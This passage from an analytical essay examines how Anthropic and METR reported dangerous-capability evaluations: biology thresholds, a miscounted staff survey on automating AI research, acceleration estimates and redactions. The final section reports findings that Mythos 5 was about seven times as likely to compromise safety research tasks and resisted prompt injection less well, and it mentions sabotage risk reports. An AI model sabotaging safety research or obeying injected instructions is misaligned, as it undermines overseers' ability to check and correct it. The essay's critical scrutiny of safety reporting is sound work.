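Anthropic also attributed the rewrite to a political climate hostile to regulation and to requirements at the higher safety levels that a company might be unable to meet alone. A company that expects to miss a requirement has a motive to replace it, so Anthropic's argument about ambiguity deserves some scepticism. But the ambiguity predated the rewrite. Epoch AI had described much the same problem nine months earlier, and Anthropic had already found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

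Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and instead asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. As written, this leaves the burden of proof with the developer, but GovAI notes that the strong argument is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally. The old policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now commits to keeping at least the ASL-3 protections.

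Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It therefore recommends that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own arguments are adequate.

The change also affected how Anthropic interprets test scores. In 2025, it treated a score above 80% on the long virology tasks as evidence that a model posed the danger. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a score only as "notable". Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%, and Anthropic concluded from these and other results that the model "may cross" CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The difference had little practical effect because Anthropic already applies the CB-1 safeguards to models of this kind as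 a precaution.

A precaution like this can leave the question open indefinitely. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff time, but outsiders learn less about what the models can do. The wording can also become more confident while the question is still open. The body of the Mythos 5.1 card calls it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1, while the executive summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities.

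### The CB-2 judgements

CB-2, Anthropic's higher biology threshold, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists throughout the work, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic puts the number of such specialists in the hundreds.

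Anthropic adopted a revised definition on 26 May 2026, saying it would "better track the threat model of concern". The next month, it released Claude Mythos 5 and judged that the model did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition is narrower because it counts only substitution for scarce human expertise, not other ways a model could help. An earlier version of the policy, from March 2025, included a threshold for substantially helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Under similar wording, Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 would have been hard to reconcile with a verdict of "not reached". Verdicts from before and after May 2026 therefore use different definitions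 and aren't directly comparable. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the definition to fit the model, and Anthropic announced the change openly.

The card for Mythos 5.1, released in September, has the most detailed published evidence for a CB-2 verdict. In one automated test, the model had to work out how unfamiliar RNA sequences function and then design better ones. Its average scores beat at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best of them. In another test, it did better than a specialised protein model at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble. Anthropic calls success on these tests necessary but insufficient for the skills they measure, so a high score could not produce a "yes", though a low score could have supported a "no".

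Anthropic also commissioned an exercise in which five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The organiser, Frontier Design Group, concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed.

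That finding is uncomfortably close to the definition of CB-2, but it is far from proof. Five teams is a very small sample, and protecting a crop is a different task from building a weapon. The specialists had the model too, so the exercise could not show whether generalists with the model would match specialists without it. A plant pathologist is also not necessarily one of the world's few hundred leading experts.

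The main evidence on the other side came from experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the rating for help at the level of a world-leading expert. Anthropic also listed weaknesses it considered disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas and tended to accept the user's framing. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, and it made plans that ignored the limits it was given.

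Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold. In the executive summary, it wrote that it holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", but in the body of the card it wrote that it had "determined" this. The summary is therefore more cautious than the body, whereas in the medical trials that Boutron and colleagues studied, the summary was usually more confident. This suggests that developers do not always remove doubt from the part most people read.

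A more specific reason for doubt is that the experts mostly used an earlier version of the model trained not to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspected that this version showed the disqualifying weaknesses more strongly than the released one, and wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence. Since the verdict relies heavily on those weaknesses, readers could reasonably lower their own confidence further. Despite the verdict, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on biology research that it had given Mythos 5, which resemble what it plans under its policy for a model that does reach CB-2.

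### Mowshowitz's objection

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, and Anthropic again placed them below CB-2. Graders had estimated that the teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, but they gave every report a low score for feasibility. The best report came from a team of specialists in viruses that infect bacteria, which suggests that human expertise still made a difference. According to the card, the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited work that was only superficially related to the problem and overestimated how novel minor variations were.

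Most participants also thought that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. This adds little evidence of danger beyond the graders' estimate, because if the work takes 15 working days without the model, nobody could expect to finish it in two.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold but objects that Anthropic did not say what result would have put it above. Mowshowitz says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen, and then decides by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz thinks this mostly leads to good decisions, but worries that because each model is only modestly better than the last, the method may miss the one that matters. Mowshowitz writes that "the frog continues to boil", an image Anthropic had used about its creative biology test in 2025.

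A list of weaknesses works as a test only if the developer settles it before seeing the results. Anthropic could argue that its list does describe what would have to change, since a model that had original ideas, challenged bad plans and reported the literature accurately would remove the stated reasons for the verdict. But the list can grow, as it did when the Mythos 5.1 card kept two weaknesses from Mythos 5 and added two that the latest red-teaming had revealed. If a later model overcomes all four, testers will probably find a fifth, since human specialists have weaknesses too.

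Anthropic could also answer that no single number would be right. The 15 working days measure how much time the model saves, while CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace a specialist. A model could save months of routine work without replacing anyone, or supply one crucial idea in an afternoon. This is a good reason not to set a trigger in working days, but a weaker reason to have no trigger at all, because some measurements fit the definition well. Anthropic could compare generalists who have the model with specialists who do not, and state beforehand how often the generalists would have to match them. It could also say how many expert ratings of 4 would change its conclusion.

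### What overall judgement gains and loses

Anthropic's experience shows that a developer might have honest reasons to abandon fixed tests. Several of the marks for Opus 4 were poor indicators of danger. Every recent model had passed one, and another may have been impossible to reach. A developer that applied such marks mechanically would have reported clear results that meant little. With an overall judgement, a developer can discount a saturated test, describe the weaknesses that experts found and admit that a verdict is uncertain. The developer can also take intermediate measures, as Anthropic did when it expanded the safeguards for Mythos 5.1 without declaring that the model had reached CB-2.

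The great advantage of the fixed marks was that outsiders could catch mistakes in them. Epoch AI noticed the odd 5× mark because Anthropic had published it. Anyone can see that Opus 4's 2.53 was just under 2.8 and that Sonnet 4's virology scores were in the middle zone, and can argue about what Anthropic did next. A reader who doubts the CB-2 verdict has nothing comparable to check. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the lower of two published marks on the RNA test and the only published mark on the virus-shell test. Neither result contradicted the verdict, because Anthropic had never said that exceeding these marks would do so.

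An overall judgement also allows a developer to use a different rule for each risk without saying so. The Mythos 5.1 card treats three risks in three different ways. For CB-1, Anthropic applied safeguards because it could not be sure that the model was below the threshold. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence and concluded that the model fell short of the threshold. For the influence-campaign test, whose worrying score Anthropic called inconclusive, the summary mentions no precaution, which is consistent with a rule of acting only on proof. Manipulation may well deserve a less cautious rule than biology because the potential harm is smaller, but readers have to work out the rules by comparing the outcomes.

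The phrase "with some uncertainty" has a similar problem, because it could describe a 5% chance that Mythos 5.1 meets the CB-2 definition or a 40% chance. Those chances call for very different responses when the harm is a pandemic. Between June and September, Anthropic's wording went from "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" to "some uncertainty", although the newer model was modestly more capable. The biologists who had tested both models rated the newer one no higher, so the milder wording may be fair. A probability next to each verdict would have shown whether Anthropic had become more confident or had only changed its phrasing.

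## How unclear answers were counted as "no" in a staff survey

Anthropic came close to collecting such probabilities in February 2026, when it asked 16 members of its technical staff whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could take over the job of an entry-level researcher. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", but Anthropic reported in its summaries that none of the 16 believed it could. Outsiders can trace how the count changed because Anthropic published the initial answers and let METR see the questions.

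### Why Anthropic relied on a survey

Anthropic's policy at the time required it to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built automated tests for this, but most had become too easy for the model. On a set of small research projects, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the threshold of 0.6. Anthropic would have ruled the capability out if the score had been below that threshold. Another task was to speed up kernels, the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Opus 4.6 made the code 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold, more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard one. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of expert work.

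Anthropic wrote in the system card that most of these tests no longer helped rule out the capability, and that its verdict rested "primarily" on the survey. It had not set a pass mark for the survey and expected only that a model at the threshold would receive "many affirmative responses" from staff in most or all parts of the company. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz asked how many people would have had to say yes to compel Anthropic to act, and whether it was more than one.

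Anthropic also changed whom it asked. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people with little experience of a model can hardly have an informed opinion of it. Both points are reasonable, but the change makes it harder to compare the results with earlier ones. Anthropic noted that the new group estimated smaller productivity gains for themselves.

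### From five to zero

Anthropic asked whether the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Several of those last five had given other answers that didn't fit. For instance, some had thought the model unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help, or had reported very little benefit from using it. Anthropic contacted all five and reported in the system card that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

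METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that one of the five never directly answered the question about the threshold, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different". That is a good reason to discard the original answer, but not to count it as a "no".

| | Below 50% | Likely or already possible | No answer |
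|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic summarised them | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The system card gives the last row's count twice, as "none of the 16" and "0 of 16". In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR called this statement inaccurate and suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

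The missing answer alone would probably not have changed the verdict. Even if that person had said yes, one in 16 is not "many". Omitting the first answers mattered more, because readers of the Risk Report could not tell that nearly a third of the respondents had changed or withdrawn their answers after Anthropic contacted them. As with the antidepressant trials that journals reported as successes, the unclear case was counted as the result its publisher preferred.

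### What a "no" meant

The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Fifteen such answers could therefore mean that staff considered the replacement nearly impossible or only slightly less likely than not. METR rated this a significant issue, meaning that it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion.

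A precautionary decision depends on whether the chance is 1% or 45%. In the earlier example, safeguards were worthwhile above a 5% chance, and these answers don't show whether respondents put the chance above or below that. Mowshowitz made a similar objection when the system card came out, arguing that ruling out a threshold requires more than thinking the model is unlikely to have crossed it, so zero out of 16 gave "a false sense of confidence".

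The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the next level of safeguards, and told respondents at the top that it was a main input on ruling that level "out or in". This is neutral about the outcome, but it reminded staff of the consequences of their answers. The label on the table with the crucial question was less neutral because it described capabilities of an entry-level researcher that "we don't expect to see" within three months, which encourages people to list what the model lacks. METR thought these features could plausibly lower the answers somewhat and rated them a minor issue.

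Anthropic's Risk Report also left out a word when it described the survey. Respondents had considered "modest" improvements to scaffolding and tools, but the report omitted "modest". Someone could believe that modest changes would not be enough but that a determined three-month effort would be. Several respondents said the model had enough "raw power" for the job but was held back by tools and missing context that would take significant effort to fix. The omission made the result sound slightly stronger than it was, and METR counted it as another minor issue.

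Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied danger. Such a follow-up can reduce the number of worrying answers but can never increase it. Suppose that, after careful thought, 4 of 16 people would say yes and 12 would say no, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The first count is six yeses, three of them mistaken. If the developer questions only those six people and the three correct themselves, the count falls to three. This is closer than six to the true count of four, but still too low, because nobody questioned the person who said no by mistake.

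Contacting staff individually may also put pressure on them. Mowshowitz wondered whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes. METR agreed that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations. Anthropic could have avoided most of the problem by also asking some of the eleven to explain their answers.

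The small sample is another weakness. If the fifteen people who answered were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, their unanimous "no" would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with up to about 18% of all technical staff thinking the replacement more likely than not. If the sixteenth person had said yes, that limit would rise to about 26%. Anthropic did not choose the group at random, so the true uncertainty could be larger.

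A bigger survey would not help if staff are poor judges of what it asks. METR's randomised trials on how AI affects software developers' productivity made it doubt that people can give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work. (People are calibrated if things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.) It especially doubted that people could judge what a model they had barely used could do with better elicitation. Anthropic disclosed that some of the respondents' experience was with versions of the model before the final one.

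The respondents' reasons may be better evidence than their votes, because others can check the reported weaknesses against the model's actual work. Respondents said that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week of ambiguous work alone, struggled to revise plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. METR recommends that future surveys include more respondents, use neutral wording, and either add an option such as "<1%" or let people enter any percentage. It also recommends describing what access each respondent had to the model and for how long.

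### METR's two-part verdict

METR concluded that the published evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. If METR had relied only on the original Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion.

Two of METR's objections concern the argument around the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that a model that couldn't automate AI research couldn't automate weapons research, for example, either. METR thought this likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. METR also objected that Anthropic mainly considered full automation. AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction. Even sixteen confident answers that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher would not rule this out.

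METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of how long a software task the model can complete, and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field. Anthropic had also given METR unpublished material, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR found this material informative but still needed the outside evidence to agree.

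Evidence from months of public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. METR's agreement is good evidence that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but it does not show that Anthropic had sufficient grounds for it in February. A developer can reach a correct conclusion using a method that would have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model.

Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's whole review, a power that METR wants to remove from future arrangements. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR reports that nothing was redacted.

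### Anthropic's case and the promised correction

Anthropic disclosed the five answers by publishing the 11–3–2 split in the system card. It also explained why it had contacted the five people and warned that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous". It called its case for ruling the capability out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and described a "gray zone" in which the distance to the threshold was unclear. In the Risk Report, it referred readers to the section of the card that contains the split. METR also learned about the missing answer from Anthropic.

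Despite the system card's verdict, Anthropic applied the safeguards attached to the threshold. The policy required a certain level of security, which Anthropic already had in place, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic wrote this case for Opus 4.6 because it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's Risk Report conveyed less of this doubt. It rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models "very low but not negligible", but the risk from automated research simply "very low". The summary described Opus 4.6 as "far from" fully automating research in key fields. Full automation is a higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher, so this doesn't contradict the system card. But someone who read only the summary would not learn that Anthropic found it hard to rule out that the model met even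 the lower bar. Because of the verdict, Anthropic also kept its analysis of automated research short, at about 5 pages compared with 45 on sabotage. It wrote that its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident about the model's limits.

On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as it then stood. METR wrote the updated version on the assumption that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it removed both complaints. The updated summary therefore contains no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, and METR explains in a footnote that this depends on a correction Anthropic had not yet made. METR published both versions in May, recommended the original, and wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public report.

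Whether Anthropic did so is unconfirmed. A copy of the Risk Report from 26 February contains the old sentence. Anthropic's system card lists changes up to 6 March, none of which concerns the survey. Both documents predate METR's review, so they can't show whether Anthropic made the correction afterwards. The list shows that Anthropic corrects much smaller things, such as a web-search score that it lowered from 83.97% to 83.73%. Even if Anthropic corrected the Risk Report, the system card would still contain "none of the 16" and "0 of 16" unless Anthropic changed those too. METR has since reviewed the August 2026 risk report, but a newer report does not correct the February one.

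Anthropic reported its next survey differently, giving the answers unedited. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, reports that one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic said it suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it had not done so this time.

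If the one respondent was not among the four, 28% of respondents gave a worrying answer about Mythos Preview, compared with 31% of first answers about the less capable Opus 4.6. The groups are too small to draw conclusions from the difference or from the lack of an increase. A survey that gives similar results for two models of different ability is a weak basis for ruling out a capability in either.

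## When the public summary is firmer than the evidence behind it

METR found the miscounted answer in the February survey because Anthropic showed it material the public never saw. Other readers get a safety document only after the developer has summarized its findings and redacted whatever it does not want outsiders to read. Either step can remove the uncertainty from a finding but keep its conclusion. Developers still have good reasons for both, since few people will read 186 pages and some of those pages might help an attacker.

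Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, shows the effects of both. About four of its 186 pages are an executive summary of findings. The shortest version of the findings is a rating of a word or two for each kind of risk, and much of the news coverage was about these ratings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

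That rating was more cautious than the argument behind it. As Mowshowitz summarises the report, Anthropic's claims added up to a "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. For automated research, the short rating didn't show that Anthropic had become less confident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, describes the rating as staying at "low" with "noticeably less conviction", because the best task-based tests had saturated. The post seems to be wrong that the rating stayed the same, since Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in February.

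### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has included an early-warning threshold for AI research that AI itself has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet this threshold, a developer must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI doing research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

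In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also gave METR a private version. The central estimate in that version was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

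In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

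Anthropic's public sentence reflected the company's best guess and was not false. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. The estimate was 1.97 with wide uncertainty, which is an inconclusive result, and Anthropic reported it to the public as a "no".

Secrecy doesn't explain the omission well. The sentence about plausibly exceeding two would not help a competitor train a model. It was also public by November, presumably through METR's posts, which Anthropic had the right to redact. Perhaps Anthropic considered it more sensitive in August, or nobody noticed that the shorter version left out something important.

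Anthropic's statements to other audiences were less firm:

| Date (2026) | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private risk report | Just below two, with more than two "plausible" |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for a share offering | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |

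The filing, which Cotra quotes, may be consistent with the August report because Anthropic's research could have sped up in between, but METR's finding is about July. Readers of the public report went almost twelve weeks without learning that Anthropic had considered a factor above two plausible.

### How close the evidence came to two

METR also spent eleven weeks studying the acceleration directly and published the results on the same day as its review, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

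The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

Even that interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

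The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

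Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on whether overall progress has to double or AI alone has to double it. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate doubled, AI alone would have raised it to only 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic could then say that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while a critic could say that overall progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. As Cotra describes the threshold, the overall rate is the relevant figure. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

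The October estimates can't establish how fast Anthropic was progressing in July, but they show that the data are consistent with figures above and below two, even after an outside team has spent weeks working with them. In a November post quoted by Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer who helps approve Anthropic's risk reports, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

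Journalists shortened METR's findings in turn, and this time their version sounded more alarming than the evidence. The one-sentence description of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, states that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". It omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because faster progress on tasks with gradable answers may not carry over to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

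### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. The METR staff involved, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free access to its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

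Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR's redaction statement adds that much of the removed evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, who need to see how the evaluator chose between the interpretations. They would lose little if a hidden document simply recorded that a model had failed a test, because any competent evaluator would report the same thing.

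Suppose the public evidence puts the chance that Anthropic has crossed the threshold at 40%. One evaluator thinks the hidden evidence is three times as likely if the threshold has been crossed as if it has not, which raises the chance to 67%. Another thinks the same evidence is three times as likely if the threshold has not been crossed, which lowers the chance to 18%. Both are honest, but a reader who can't see the evidence can't tell which is right. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

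In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as implying that the unpublished case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but it is an inference from what METR was allowed to publish. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit their expectations.

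Anthropic did let METR publish one important kind of private evidence, the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that with these models included, one can no longer argue that the rate of progress has not changed apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, as one could from released models alone. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. A public record limited to released models would therefore have supported a more reassuring conclusion, even if every published score were correct.

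### The case for redaction

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, as information about computing power and training often is. The first reason is hard to dispute for biology. If an attacker knew exactly where a model had helped with a weapon and where it had failed, they could work out which steps to get help with elsewhere.

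For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial argument, but it is also a safety argument, because if AI progress is dangerously fast, publishing instructions for making it faster would be a mistake. The company's position is at least consistent with the September call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down.

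One redaction can serve both purposes, and outsiders cannot tell which one motivated it. The argument also applies much better to methods than to conclusions. Details of a training technique might help a competitor, but competitors would learn very little about how to speed up their own progress from an estimate that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.97. An evaluator could often remove the method and still report the size of the effect, the uncertainty and which conclusion the evidence supports.

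Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Researchers at AI companies learn how their competitors handle safety problems mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists, who gain less from faster development than company employees do, can challenge an interpretation only if they can see the evidence behind it. Published evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only verdicts, a company could hire a friendly one and few people would notice.

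Cotra accepts that evaluators will sometimes have to redact intellectual property. METR's own report on an incident involving the company Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code.

Strict disclosure rules could also discourage developers from looking for risks, because a company that must publish every worrying result has a reason to run fewer tests. METR has acknowledged that this might happen, according to a machine-written summary on the website PulseAugur. METR's proposed options include sharing sensitive findings with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no assessment, and suggests that the US Congress demand the full version.

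That seems a fair judgement of the November assessment. METR's access gave the public evidence it would not otherwise have had, and METR could tell readers that important parts were missing. The argument from sensitivity supports the public August report much less, because what that report left out was a sentence expressing doubt about the conclusion.

### On whose terms evaluators publish

An evaluator's statement that nothing was removed means more if the evaluator was free to report a removal. METR's agreements with Anthropic have changed on this point during 2026.

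Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. The review, published on 20 October, used only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, without altering any conclusions.

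Anthropic could redact non-public information from the two documents of 5 November. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's statement of the terms does not mention a veto.

| METR document | Anthropic's rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report's section on automated research | Veto | No redactions |
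| Review of the August report's section on misalignment | Veto and redaction of any part | No redactions, minor wording changes |
| Review of the August report's section on automated research | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes all redactions important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of acceleration | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

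The October review contained less to redact because its authors had seen only one internal document, so the last column doesn't show that the older terms were better. A veto can also influence a review without being used, since an evaluator who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism in advance.

A veto creates publication bias as well. The public sees only the reviews the company allows, and a blocked review might leave no trace. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and vetoes the two harshest. Readers would see the other eight, each with an accurate statement that nothing had been redacted. A right to disclose redactions prevents this only if it also covers decisions to block an entire review.

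Other arrangements, such as Anthropic's right to edit METR's public summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, give the developer a lighter or less visible influence. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. This statement is useful because it lets readers infer that METR considered nothing important to be missing from passages without a note.

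An evaluator can also check the developer's own redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts of its first report on sabotage by its models in October 2025. For the next report, METR saw the unredacted text and discussed the cuts made for the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally presented clearly, but that further analysis would help in some places. A reviewer with both versions can notice when a cut changes the meaning, which is how the difference between "not yet" and "plausible" came to light.

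This kind of check is not guaranteed. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not. METR's reviews appeared two to three months after the report, by which time most people interested in its conclusions had presumably read them.

Government testers may have even less control over how their findings reach the public. A developer that receives their results can decide whether to include them in its system card, and where in that long document to put them. Anthropic understandably did not publish a US agency's nuclear results for Claude Opus 4. In June 2026, it did publish an unwelcome finding from the UK's AI Security Institute in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but critics objected to how Anthropic framed it.

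### Regressions beneath a reassuring headline

The critics were researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, whose Centre for AI Security and Safety compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises their findings. They identified three safety regressions, meaning respects in which the new model was worse than its predecessors:

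- In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks.
- The model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads.
- The model handled risks of self-harm less well.

Anthropic disclosed all three, but the researchers think it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed. The practice resembles the spin in medical papers.

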